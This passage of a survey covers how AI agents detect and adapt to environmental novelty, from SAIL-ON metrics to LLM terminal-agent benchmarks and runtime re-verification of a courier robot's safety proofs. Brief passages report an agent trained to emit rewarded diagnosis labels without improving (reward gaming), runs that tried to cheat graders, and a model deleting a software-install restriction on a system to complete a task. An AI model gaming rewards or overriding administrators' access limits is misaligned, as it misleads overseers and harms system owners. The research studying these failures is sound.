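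PTI can be high because the baseline is very poor. If the courier completed 3 per cent of its deliveries on the slippery floor and the baseline 1 per cent, its PTI would be 0.75, which is higher than the 0.67 it gets for completing 60 per cent. Similarly, on one of the hardest novelties, agent B was scoring nearly three times as much as the baseline by the end of the trials, but its score over all the novel levels was only about 14 per cent of the baseline's normal score.

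NRP avoids this problem, but its value depends on whether the change makes the task harder or easier. On one novelty that made scoring easier, agent A did slightly better than the baseline had on normal levels. But the baseline did slightly better than agent A on the same novel levels, so agent A had not adapted.

An agent can also get good reaction scores without detecting the novelty. Suppose another courier never exceeds 1.2 m/s, so it can stop within its sensor range even if its braking halves. It might complete 70 per cent of its deliveries on either floor. Its ONRP would be 0.7/0.8 ≈ 0.88 and its OPTI 0.7/1.0 = 0.70, both higher than those of the courier that adapted, although its CDT would be zero. Holder and colleagues call such agents *robust* and report that some appeared in the programme.

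Pinto and colleagues had a measure that would distinguish the two couriers. It divides an agent's final performance by the sum of its initial and final performance after the change. The adapting courier scores 0.7/(0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.64 and the slow one scores 0.5, which means no improvement. But an agent that adapted at once would also score 0.5. The final eight metrics do not include this measure, but comparing IPTI with APTI gives much the same information.

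### False alarms per trial and per hour

Statisticians had been measuring detection delay long before SAIL-ON. In the *CUSUM* method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, a program adds up deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. Suppose the courier normally stops in 0.75 m. After each stop, it adds the stopping distance minus 0.80 m to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. If the limit is 0.5 m, two stops of 1.25 m raise the alarm. Ten stops of 0.85 m would also raise it, although a test that checked each stop separately with a 10 cm tolerance would miss them all.

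Designers of such detectors usually report the delay with the rate of false alarms. An *activity monitoring operating characteristic* (AMOC) curve plots the delay against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The five thresholds for the loaded die, from four sixes to eight, each give one point on such a curve.

Pinto and colleagues recorded only whether a trial contained a false alarm. Their agents knew that each trial had one change, so a single early report made the answer wrong. They also showed why ordinary accuracy would be misleading. On one novelty, agent A labelled 93 per cent of levels correctly but raised a false alarm in 16 per cent of trials. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on normal and novel levels, is 0.5 both for an agent that always reports novelty and for one that never does, while CDT is zero for both.

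The formulas for their detection measures are independent of the number of normal instances, as they say, but an agent with a steady rate of false alarms will still do worse in longer trials. The die detector with a threshold of six sixes raises a false alarm about once in 1,500 rolls, so its chance of a false alarm is about 6 per cent in a trial with 100 normal rolls and 49 per cent in one with 1,000. A hospital deciding whether to buy a courier robot would need to know the false-alarm rate, because the robot may work for months between real changes.

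### NovGrid's measures of recovery

Researchers who study reinforcement learning often leave detection out altogether. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, provided a toolkit that changes the rules of small grid worlds, along with four measures of how a learner copes:

- *resilience*: how much better than a random agent it performs after the change, before it has learned anything new
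- *one-shot adaptive performance*: its performance after one episode in the changed world
- *adaptive efficiency*: the number of steps it needs before its performance levels off
- *asymptotic adaptive performance*: the level it finally reaches, compared with a random agent's

They tested PPO, a standard learner, on a six-by-six grid with two keys and a locked door. After 500,000 steps, the other key began to open the door. PPO's resilience was 0.05 and its one-shot performance was 0.22. Its performance took about 300,000 more steps to level off at 0.8. SAIL-ON's INRP and ONRP would record the low start and partial recovery but not how many steps the recovery took, which may be the most important figure for a real robot.

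Adaptive efficiency has the same weakness as FN-CDT. In his thesis, Balloch calculated it only from runs that levelled off successfully both before and after the change. A method that usually fails but occasionally recovers fast can look efficient, so he also reported how often each method recovered.

### What SAIL-ON found

Holder and colleagues drew several lessons from the programme's three main evaluations. The group included Ted Senator, who managed SAIL-ON for DARPA, and Bryan Loyall, who led work on the Coltrane agent. They were writing as insiders, but they are frank about what didn't work.

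Their finding that reaction did not depend directly on accurate detection fits the published examples. Agent A correctly detected one Angry Birds novelty in 84 per cent of trials, with an average delay of about nine levels, but scored nothing on the novel levels. The Monopoly agent showed the opposite pattern on hard changes to the board. Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent must divide its resources between looking for novelty and coping with it. A designer with a limited budget might do better to make the agent robust first, although detection still matters when the right response is to stop and call somebody.

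The programme found that characterising a novelty brought little benefit. This may be partly because agents in the final phase had to describe novelties using the eight types.

Researchers have found that interactive and perceptual tasks need different methods. A game-playing agent gets feedback from every move and can try things out, while an image classifier may need a person to supply the correct labels.

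The evaluators graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, and had hoped to predict how hard a novelty would be. In *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring a domain's complexity as a step towards predicting difficulty. They separated properties of the domain itself, such as the number of possible states, from those that depend on the agent's goals and skills. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor and colleagues went further and claimed that their framework "enables quantitative predictions" of difficulty. By 2025, Holder and colleagues, who include one of the framework's developers, had concluded that no clear set of variables determines how difficult a task is, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent. The Monopoly agent's success on "hard" boards is one example. Evaluators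 can therefore interpret an NRP of 0.75 only by running other agents on the same novelties.

### People and agents in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 programs with 47 people, none of them experienced players. It combined eight novelties, one of each SAIL-ON type, with five physical problems, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target. Each person played ten trials, each with one to four normal tasks followed by four novel ones. The programs played 40 trials of each combination, each with up to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones.

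Four programs had to detect the change themselves, which they did by monitoring how often they passed tasks. The delays below include the task on which the player reports the novelty, so the best possible value is 1. The programs' figures are averages over the eight novelties.

| Player | Correctly detected trials | Average delay (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| people | 96% | 1.07 |
| Datalab, a planner with six strategies | 45% | 8 |
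| Eagle's Wing, which chooses among five strategies | 45% | 10 |
| random shots | 28% | 15 |
| Pig Shooter, which aims only at pigs | 15% | 5 |

Pig Shooter had the shortest delay of any program but the fewest correct detections, a pattern that averaging the delay over successful trials can hide. Some correct detections happen by chance, as the random player's 28 per cent shows.

The contest favoured people in novelty detection. They had at most four normal tasks, so they had few opportunities for a false alarm, and the researchers asked them after every task whether they had noticed anything new. The novelties were also hard to overlook, because Gamage and colleagues designed every novel task so that the old solution no longer worked.

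The conditions for adaptation favoured the programs, because the researchers told the learning agents when the novelty arrived and gave them ten times as many novel tasks. The next table gives the percentage of tasks passed in the second half of the novel period. DQN is a neural network that learns the value of each possible shot. A "fixed" agent stopped learning before the trial, and an "adaptive" agent used an extra component designed for novelty.

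| Change | People | Adaptive DQN | Fixed DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| an object has a new colour | 95 | 79 | 65 |
| a fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 73 | 6 |
| rising air pushes harder | 78 | 56 | 7 |
| round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 75 | 10 |
| the slingshot is on the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| gravity is inverted | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| rising air now pushes down | 78 | 45 | 7 |
| a storm starts after the first bird | 76 | 21 | 27 |

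The adaptive version recovered well from several changes. It eventually outperformed people on the magnetic objects, but needed more than the four tasks people were given. It failed completely when the slingshot moved or gravity was inverted. Gamage and colleagues explain that it aimed with a trajectory calculator written for the normal game. The agent could learn where to aim but could not change the calculator, so more practice would not have helped.

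People also sometimes adapted without noticing a change. When the rising air pushed harder in the simplest problem, they only had to adjust their aim slightly, and their success did not depend on whether they had reported a change. The programs tested were from 2023 and none used a large language model, so these results are a poor guide to how today's systems would compare with people.

### Can an evaluator write an open-world test?

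Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet, so no evaluator can include them in a test. DARPA asked for generators with unpredictable output instead of large collections of prepared situations, but someone still has to decide what a generator can alter. NovGrid, for example, never changes the agent's goal, the number of its actions or the format of its observations.

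SAIL-ON's agent designers also knew more than the designer of a hospital robot would. They knew the eight types of novelty, and they knew that each trial would contain one change that lasted until the end. HYDRA's designers built the assumption of a single, lasting change into their agent.

Even so, an evaluator can test an agent on something its designers did not anticipate. A wet floor is outside the courier's vocabulary if the courier's model has no way to represent it, even if an evaluator wet the floor on purpose. With enough hidden novelties, the scores are good evidence of how an agent copes with changes of that general kind, but they cannot show how it would cope with hazards that the evaluators also failed to imagine, or how often such hazards occur. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024) argues that machines need to handle "structurally unexpected"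 changes, which is harder to test when evaluators and designers have agreed on a list of novelty types.

Keeping the novelties secret makes the test fairer but the results harder to check. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that peer reviewers struggle to verify results when the novelties are hidden, but still consider the separation essential. A reader of the Monopoly results, for example, cannot judge whether the "hard" changes were subtle or obvious. Gamage and colleagues instead published their novelties, with a generator that can produce any number of tasks from them. Anyone can repeat their experiment, but the generator only rearranges the objects, and a designer can now build an agent for those eight changes.

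Evaluators could publish each set of novelties after using it and write new ones for the next round. Outsiders could then check old results without spoiling future tests, but someone would have to keep funding new novelties, and DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page lists the programme as complete.

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* uses the term "open-world evaluation" in a different sense, for tests of AI models on long, messy tasks in real settings, such as shipping a product or dealing with a government bureaucracy. It also introduces CRUX, a project by 17 researchers to run such tests. Real settings, unlike SAIL-ON's simulators, can produce surprises that no evaluator wrote. But evaluators can calculate a detection delay or an NRP only if someone records when a surprise arrives and how a baseline agent copes with it.

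## Language-model agents in changed software environments

An evaluator who wants to surprise an agent has to know what the agent assumes. For the planners and BDI agents described so far, the evaluator can find these assumptions in the agent's model or program. An agent built on a large language model usually has no explicit model of its environment. It receives an instruction and some tools, and relies on its training for everything else.

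A language model can describe most things that might go wrong, including read-only directories and the wet floors for which the courier robot has no symbol. But nobody has written down what the agent takes for granted. If a user asks it to save a report in a directory called /workspace, it will usually just write the file. There is no entry such as writable(/workspace) for a monitor to check, so the assumption that the directory is writable shows only in the command the agent issues. Ordinary instructions also lack the rule for missing facts that ClosureBench's prompts stated.

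In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "static world assumption" for the premise that tools, their formats and their rules stay the same between training and use. They trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to use tools, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Both versions did worse when the tools changed.

### Finding an assumption and breaking it

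*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that infers an agent's assumptions from its successful runs. The paper studies *terminal agents*, language models that type commands into a computer's command line and read the output. Each task consists of an instruction, a software environment and a grader script that checks the result, and AGNI changes only the environment.

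One of their examples is a successful run that writes a file to /workspace. A novelty based on it would go through these steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt passes.
2. An analyst model reads the attempts and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them. Here it would list that /workspace is writable, which nothing in the instruction guarantees.
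3. Another model proposes changes that would break an assumption on the list, such as making /workspace read-only. AGNI discards duplicates and impractical proposals.
4. A model implements the change and writes an adapted solution, which might restore write access before saving the file. The adapted solution must pass the grader, and the original reference solution must fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times, and at least one attempt must pass.
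6. A model reads these attempts. It rejects the task if any attempt passed without adapting to the change, or if any tried to cheat the grader.

The two tests in step 4 show that the change matters and that the task is still possible. GPT-5.5 is used as every model in the list.

In one of the resulting tasks, the agent has to count the log lines that contain ERROR, WARNING or INFO. AGNI changed the logs' text encoding to UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, examined the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right answer. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspect, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent. This is the same error as applying negation as failure to an incomplete belief base, although GPT-5.5 could certainly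 have named the encoding.

### Measuring adaptation

Singh and colleagues compare an agent's success rate on three versions of a task: the original ("base"), the changed one ("novel"), and the changed one with a note that describes the change but not how to deal with it ("disclosed"). They define

adaptation gap = base − novel

disclosure gain = disclosed − novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

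If an agent solves 90 per cent of the original tasks, 60 per cent of the changed ones and 81 per cent of the changed ones with the note, its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points and its recovery fraction is 0.7. These measures compare the agent's own scores, so they don't require a baseline agent, unlike SAIL-ON's reaction metrics. They don't include a detection delay, because the change is present from the first command.

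The researchers tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five runs per task. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on the original and changed tasks.

| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
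| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every collection. The average gap was smallest on TB-2, at 16.5 points, but the weaker models solved few of the unchanged tasks there to begin with. Mistral Large 3's success rate on TB-2 fell by only about 14 points, but that was a two-thirds drop.

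Singh and colleagues conclude that skill at the original tasks does not reliably predict adaptation, but the link is weak only between models of similar skill. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi 2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones. Across all seven models, however, the two ET-eval scores correlate at about 0.92, and on TB-Lite the models rank in the same order on the original and changed tasks. Someone choosing between two good models would need to test them on changed tasks, but a model that struggles with the original tasks is unlikely to do well on changed ones.

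### What disclosure recovers

On ET-eval, the note recovered 71.7 per cent of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent for individual models. So the models could usually adapt to a change once the note described it.

Diagnosis also seems to have been the main difficulty in a benchmark with different tasks and faults. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,106 tasks in which tools timed out, renamed their fields, lost parts of a request or contradicted one another. A correct answer was always reachable, but the best of 12 models found it only 51 per cent of the time. On a sample of 200 tasks, they gave five models a second chance after each failure, either with a hint describing the fault or with ten extra rounds and no hint. The hint raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, recovering roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the success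 lost to the faults. The extra rounds added only 3.5 to 11.5 points.

This comparison makes it unlikely that the hints worked just by giving the models more time. However, the evaluators offered either kind of help only after determining that an agent had failed, which a deployed agent would have to discover for itself.

### From noticing to revising

An agent can see evidence of a change without using it. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on changed tasks and mark how far each one got. A run *recognized* the change if the agent treated something as unexpected, *diagnosed* it if the agent identified the cause well enough to guide a response, and *revised* its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle. Two models illustrate the difference on ET-eval:

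| Share of runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognized | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| solved the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Grok 4.20 recognized changes as often as GPT-5.5 but was much less likely to work out the cause. It repeated a failed approach in 41 per cent of its runs, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. Grok solved the task 64 per cent of the time when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, compared with 20 per cent when it revised without one. Some of that difference may arise because changes that are hard to diagnose are also hard to get around.

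GPT-5.5 rarely failed after recognizing a change. Most of its failures probably occurred in the 19 per cent of runs in which it never treated anything as unexpected. In one of these runs, it built the login service it had been assigned and confirmed that the file existed, but never started the program, so it did not discover that an altered database setting prevented the service from running. Better diagnosis would not have helped, because the agent had nothing to diagnose until it ran the program.

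Faults that produce no error message are difficult for other agents too. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 327 shopping tasks and a searchable collection of 1,665 tools, then secretly replaced some of the tools that led to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9 per cent to 11.4 per cent when only the longest route to the answer remained. Agents were especially vulnerable when a replaced tool gave no explicit error, for example when it gave a customer's refund status as "tuna". *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of automated code repair, cites a related finding by Kraishan that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

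Agents also often ignore unexpected help. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task somewhere the agent was likely to find it. On command-line tasks, three models found the solution file in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In a simulation of everyday apps, GPT-OSS-120B saw documentation in 98 per cent of runs stating that a certain command returned the complete solution, but used the command in fewer than 1 per cent.

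Agents that ignore such a file don't seem to be trying to avoid what looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model check the agents' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a trap. Usually the agent didn't mention the solution at all. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of why a model acts, but agents used the solutions more often when they reasoned for longer, which also counts against deliberate avoidance.

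### More reasoning and more training

Models often adapt better when they reason for longer before each command. On changed ET-eval tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 per cent with low reasoning effort and 61.9 per cent with high effort, and GPT-OSS-120B improved from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent. Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort, solving 74.7 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent at high effort. Engländer and colleagues also found mixed results. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's use of the planted solutions rose from 11 to 37 per cent on command-line tasks but stayed near zero in the simulated apps.

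Singh and colleagues also tried training, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They rewarded it for completing tasks, and measured its success on ET-eval tasks that it had not seen in training:

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 tasks, each in its original and changed form | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| the same, with the agent stating the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% |

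Training on only the original tasks mainly improved performance on those tasks, so the adaptation gap grew from 29 to 46 points. Adding changed tasks to the training raised success on new changed tasks without lowering it on the original ones. In the last version, the agent labelled each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

The researchers then tried rewarding these labels directly. One version rewarded the agent for trying new fixes if it had followed a failed command with a diagnosis or revision. The agent labelled a command as diagnosis or revision soon after 88 per cent of failures, up from 32 per cent. But 41 per cent of its commands failed, up from 17 per cent, and its success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1 per cent. It had apparently learned to produce the behaviour that was rewarded without getting better at finding causes.

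Engländer and colleagues tried three times to train agents by imitation to use unexpected information, but no attempt worked. Their results may differ from AGNI's because an agent can pass their tasks while ignoring the planted solution, whereas an agent that ignores the change in AGNI's training tasks usually fails and receives no reward. The AGNI results call for caution because the same pipeline made the changes for both training and testing. On TB-Lite, whose original tasks come from another source, including changed tasks in training raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

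### How the filters shape the results

AGNI keeps a changed task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts. It therefore discards every task that GPT-5.5 can never solve, and it would have a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of discarding a task that GPT-5.5 had a 10 per cent chance of solving on each attempt. GPT-5.5's score of 74.5 per cent on ET-eval is therefore probably higher than it would be on an unfiltered set of solvable changed tasks.

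Other steps make the changes more disruptive than typical software updates. The original reference solution has to fail, and the prompts are designed to produce changes that a weaker or less careful agent will mishandle. Most real updates would leave most tasks unaffected. The adaptation gap therefore measures the effect of an important assumption failing, but cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

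Because GPT-5.5 both solves the tasks and invents the changes, the changes might have mattered only to its own strategies. However, Singh and colleagues found that the other models interacted with the changed component in at least 90 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 also judges the runs. The figures for recognition and diagnosis depend on its judgement, as do the ratings of realism, but the success rates come from the graders. GPT-5.5 rated 72 per cent of its own changes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

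Many of the changes are familiar faults. One script failed because its first line ended in an extra character, as often happens with files from Windows, and a software installer failed because a configuration file stopped it from searching for packages. Programmers have discussed both problems online for years, so the models have probably read about them. These changes contradict the agent's assumptions during a run, but the model already has the concepts to describe them, and the agent may diagnose them by recalling somebody else's answer. The results are weaker evidence of how agents would handle faults that nobody has described, such as those in a company's private software.

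AGNI's definition of adaptation also leaves open whether the agent should have made the repair. In the installer task, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded by deleting the restriction from the system's configuration file. The user had asked for a working installer, so this was reasonable, but on a company's computer an administrator might have added the restriction to keep out unapproved software. Likewise, somebody may have made /workspace read-only to protect its contents. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating operational constraints, and suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access limits.

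None of the seven models in the AGNI study comes from Anthropic or Google. Tian and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model, which solved 41 and 42 per cent of their faulty tasks. Developers have since released stronger models, and the studies don't show how large the adaptation gaps of those models are, or whether diagnosis is still their main difficulty. Singh and colleagues also did not test several changes at once or very long tasks, where an early wrong diagnosis could affect much of the later work.

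## Verifying an agent again after it changes its model

When an agent edits a configuration file or lowers its estimate of how well it can brake, any proof that engineers completed beforehand applies only to the old version. That proof showed that A ∥ E ⊨ P, meaning that agent A satisfies property P when it runs in the environment described by model E. The repair replaces E with a new model, E′, and usually changes the agent's plans too, producing a new agent, A′. Nobody has yet checked whether A′ ∥ E′ ⊨ P. The repair may have made the agent safer, but it may also have replaced one wrong prediction with another.

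To restore the guarantee, engineers or their software have to record what changed, find the proved properties that depended on it, and check those properties again. They also have to restrict what the agent does until the check is finished.

### The courier's new speed limit

Suppose the courier robot has learned that it brakes at only 0.75 m/s² on wet floors, and it now treats every floor as if it might be wet. Its engineers had proved three properties:

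| Property | What the proof relies on |
|---|---|
| The robot never hits a stationary obstacle that it detects 1.0 m ahead | braking, top speed, sensor range |
| It either delivers a parcel or reports that it can't | doors, moves, the plan for reporting |
| It drives its 200 m round in under 170 seconds | distance, speed |

The new braking figure affects the first property. The robot can stop within 1.0 m only if v²/(2 × 0.75) ≤ 1.0, so the proof now holds only up to √1.5, or about 1.22 m/s. Neither of the other two proofs mentions braking. The second still holds, but the new speed limit affects the third. At 1.22 m/s the round takes 164 seconds, so the third property still holds, but an engineer who rechecked only the proofs that mention braking would not have known that.

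Any error in the estimate also carries over into the new proof. If the true figure could be as low as 0.65 m/s², the limit is √1.3, or about 1.14 m/s. A robot driving at 1.22 m/s on such a floor would hit the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s, even though every step of the revised proof was valid. At 1.14 m/s the round takes 175 seconds, which breaks the third property. The engineers would then have to extend the deadline, or fit better tyres or a longer-range sensor.

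More measurements allow a higher limit. Suppose the robot's measurements average 0.75 m/s², and the random error in each has a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s². A cautious figure is the average minus two standard errors, which is too high only about 2 per cent of the time.

| Stops measured | Cautious braking figure (m/s²) | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 1.14 |
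| 36 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 225 | 0.73 | 1.21 |

These figures are valid only if all wet floors are equally slippery. If a cleaner switches to a soapier detergent, even 225 stops on the old floors give no lower bound for the new ones.

### What the robot does in the meantime

A robot that has just found its model to be wrong needs a fallback behavior that doesn't depend on the part of the model in doubt. At 0.5 m/s, the courier can stop within 1.0 m as long as its braking is at least 0.125 m/s², a twelfth of the original figure. The engineers could prove this before the robot starts work and have it slow to 0.5 m/s whenever a repair to its model is waiting to be checked. Its round would take 400 seconds at that speed, so the restriction is practical only if the check is fairly quick. A fallback that relied on braking hard from full speed would be useless, because its proof would use the braking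 figure that had just been found wrong.

A *shield* applies such a fallback automatically. It monitors an agent's intended actions and overrides any that it cannot establish as safe. Engineers usually compute a shield for one fixed safety requirement. If the requirement changes, they have to compute the shield again, and the delay could be fatal. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes shields that engineers prepare for a set of possible requirements. When the agent finds out which requirement applies, a fast procedure adapts the shield to it. The experiments used a robot in unknown territory whose safety requirement changed as it discovered new obstacles. Such a shield could handle the trolley in the courier's corridor, but not a requirement outside the prepared set.

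Slowing down or stopping is not always safe, as with a space probe during its braking burn. *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning* (Stringer, 2025) gives the example of a drone with failing rotors that loses an extra 10 m of altitude whenever it performs a certain manoeuvre. If the drone repeats the manoeuvre to learn its new effects, it may hit the ground, so Stringer recommends a controlled stop instead. For a drone, that presumably means landing, which also depends on the rotors.

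### Checking again with new numbers

The easiest change to check is a new value for a parameter already in the model. *Runtime quantitative verification*, which Radu Calinescu and colleagues have developed for self-adaptive software, checks such changes in probabilistic models. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which a Bayesian estimator updates the model's parameters from data collected at runtime. A model checker then verifies the updated model, which can reveal that the system is violating a requirement or is about to.

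Suppose the hospital requires the courier to succeed at the first attempt in at least 90 per cent of its deliveries. A delivery succeeds if the door is open, which has probability p, or if the door is shut and a nurse opens it in time, which has probability q. The chance of success is therefore

p + (1 − p)q

The engineers estimated p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, which gives a success rate of 95 per cent. Then the wards change their routine, and only half the doors are open when the robot arrives. If the estimator gives the original estimate of p the weight of 100 trips, its new estimate after 100 real trips is (90 + 50)/200 = 0.7. The check then gives a success rate of 85 per cent, but the true rate is 75 per cent. Meeting the requirement takes a p of at least 0.8, so the check first fails after 34 trips, although the robot has been missing its target since the first trip. Checking more often would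 not shorten this delay, because the estimator causes it. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns this part of the problem, the use of observations of a whole system to estimate the parameters of its model.

Real models have many more states, and checking one from the beginning may take too long. Engineers can reduce the work by deriving a formula like the one above before deployment, so that the robot only has to substitute new values. They can also check *incrementally*. If they divide the hospital model into floors and store the result for each, a change on the third floor requires rechecking only that floor and its connections to the rest. *Finding the Best Partitioning Policy for Efficient Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2021) addresses how to divide a model. Incremental checking helps less when a change, such as a lower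 braking figure, applies to every floor.

### Proving the revision procedure beforehand

Engineers can avoid most of the work at runtime by proving, before deployment, that a property will hold for every value the agent might learn. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is

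θu + φ

where θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller knows only a lower and an upper bound on θ, written θ_low and θ_high, and an upper bound on φ, written φ_high. It uses θ_high and φ_high to calculate how much speed the train might gain before the next decision. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least θ_low B − φ_high. Feng and colleagues prove that the train stops in time, whatever the three bounds turn out to be, provided they are correct and this braking rate is positive.

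The courier could use the braking part of this proof. Its strongest braking command is 1.5 m/s². With θ_low = 0.5 and φ_high = 0.1, its guaranteed braking is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.65 m/s², which gives the speed limit of 1.14 m/s. If further stops show that θ is at least 0.52 and φ is at most 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.73 m/s² and the speed limit to 1.21 m/s. The courier can revise the limit using only arithmetic, because the proof already covers the new values.

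The proof is useful only if the robot infers correct bounds from its measurements, so Feng and colleagues also require a proof of each rule for updating those bounds. In another version of the example, the slope of the train's track varies. One rule assumes that the slope's effect changes by at most k per metre. If the effect is at most 0.10 m/s² at one point and k is 0.02, it can be at most 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20 m/s² five metres further on. An expert proves once that this inference is valid, and the train can then apply it anywhere.

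Measurements contain random errors, so the guarantee is probabilistic, and each revision adds a chance of error. If the courier revised its limit every day for 30 days, with a 2 per cent risk each time, the chance that at least one limit was wrong could be as high as 60 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the courier would have to divide that 1 per cent among the revisions. An agent in Feng and colleagues' framework can learn how best to allocate such a safety budget.

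In this framework, the bounds can only become tighter. The agent starts cautiously and gains freedom as it learns, and it never has to reclassify a safe state as unsafe. The courier instead started with a braking figure that was too high. To use the method, its engineers would have had to begin with a bound low enough for wet floors, which would have required them to suspect already that braking could vary. The rule for slopes has a similar limit, because it suits a gentle gradient, but braking can change abruptly at the edge of a puddle.

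### Several verified models at once

If engineers can foresee several ways the world might work, they can model each one and prove a controller safe for it before deployment. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) give the agent a set of these models and let it take only actions that are safe under all of them. After each action, the agent discards every model that the result contradicts. It usually faces fewer restrictions as the set shrinks, and one version of their algorithm favours actions whose results will distinguish between the remaining models.

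Suppose the courier has three models of the floor. Driving at 1.2 m/s is safe under all three, and when the courier brakes from that speed, it measures a stopping distance of 0.72 m.

| Model | Braking (m/s²) | Speed limit (m/s) | Predicted stop from 1.2 m/s | After the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1.50 | 1.50 (its top speed) | 0.48 m | discarded |
| damp | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.72 m | kept |
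| wet | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.96 m | discarded |

The robot's limit rises from 1.22 to 1.41 m/s, and no one has to prove anything new.

Fulton and Platzer proved that an agent of this kind never enters an unsafe state, assuming that one of its original models is accurate. That assumption can fail in two ways. First, the floor may change after the robot has discarded the right model. If the corridor becomes wet once only the "damp" model remains, a robot driving at 1.41 m/s will still be moving at about 0.7 m/s when it reaches an obstacle 1.0 m ahead. Fulton and Platzer partly remedy this in tasks with several stages by restoring the full set of models at the start of each stage. The robot could do this whenever it entered a new corridor.

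The second is that all the models may be inaccurate. On a soapy floor with braking of 0.5 m/s², the stop would take 1.44 m, which contradicts all three, so the robot would discard them. The basic algorithm permits any action that is safe under every remaining model, so with no models left it would permit every action. The theorem excludes this case, but a real robot needs an extra rule that invokes the fallback when no model is left.

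Fulton and Platzer also describe *verification-preserving model updates*, which produce more models. Each update changes the equations for the environment, the controller and the proof together, so the new model comes with its own proof. One update adds a disturbance to a model that assumed perfect sensors and actuators. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and increases the distance the controller must keep. Engineers would normally apply these updates at design time, because computing a new model and its proof takes a lot of processing.

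In a simulated test, a car had to follow another at a safe distance while an unknown factor distorted its acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method that relied on a single model, and had no safety violations. The set of models included the correct one, as the theorem assumes, so the test confirms the theorem only under that assumption. Fulton and Platzer simplified the models for the simulation and translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs didn't cover the exact code that ran.

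### Changed actions and patched plans

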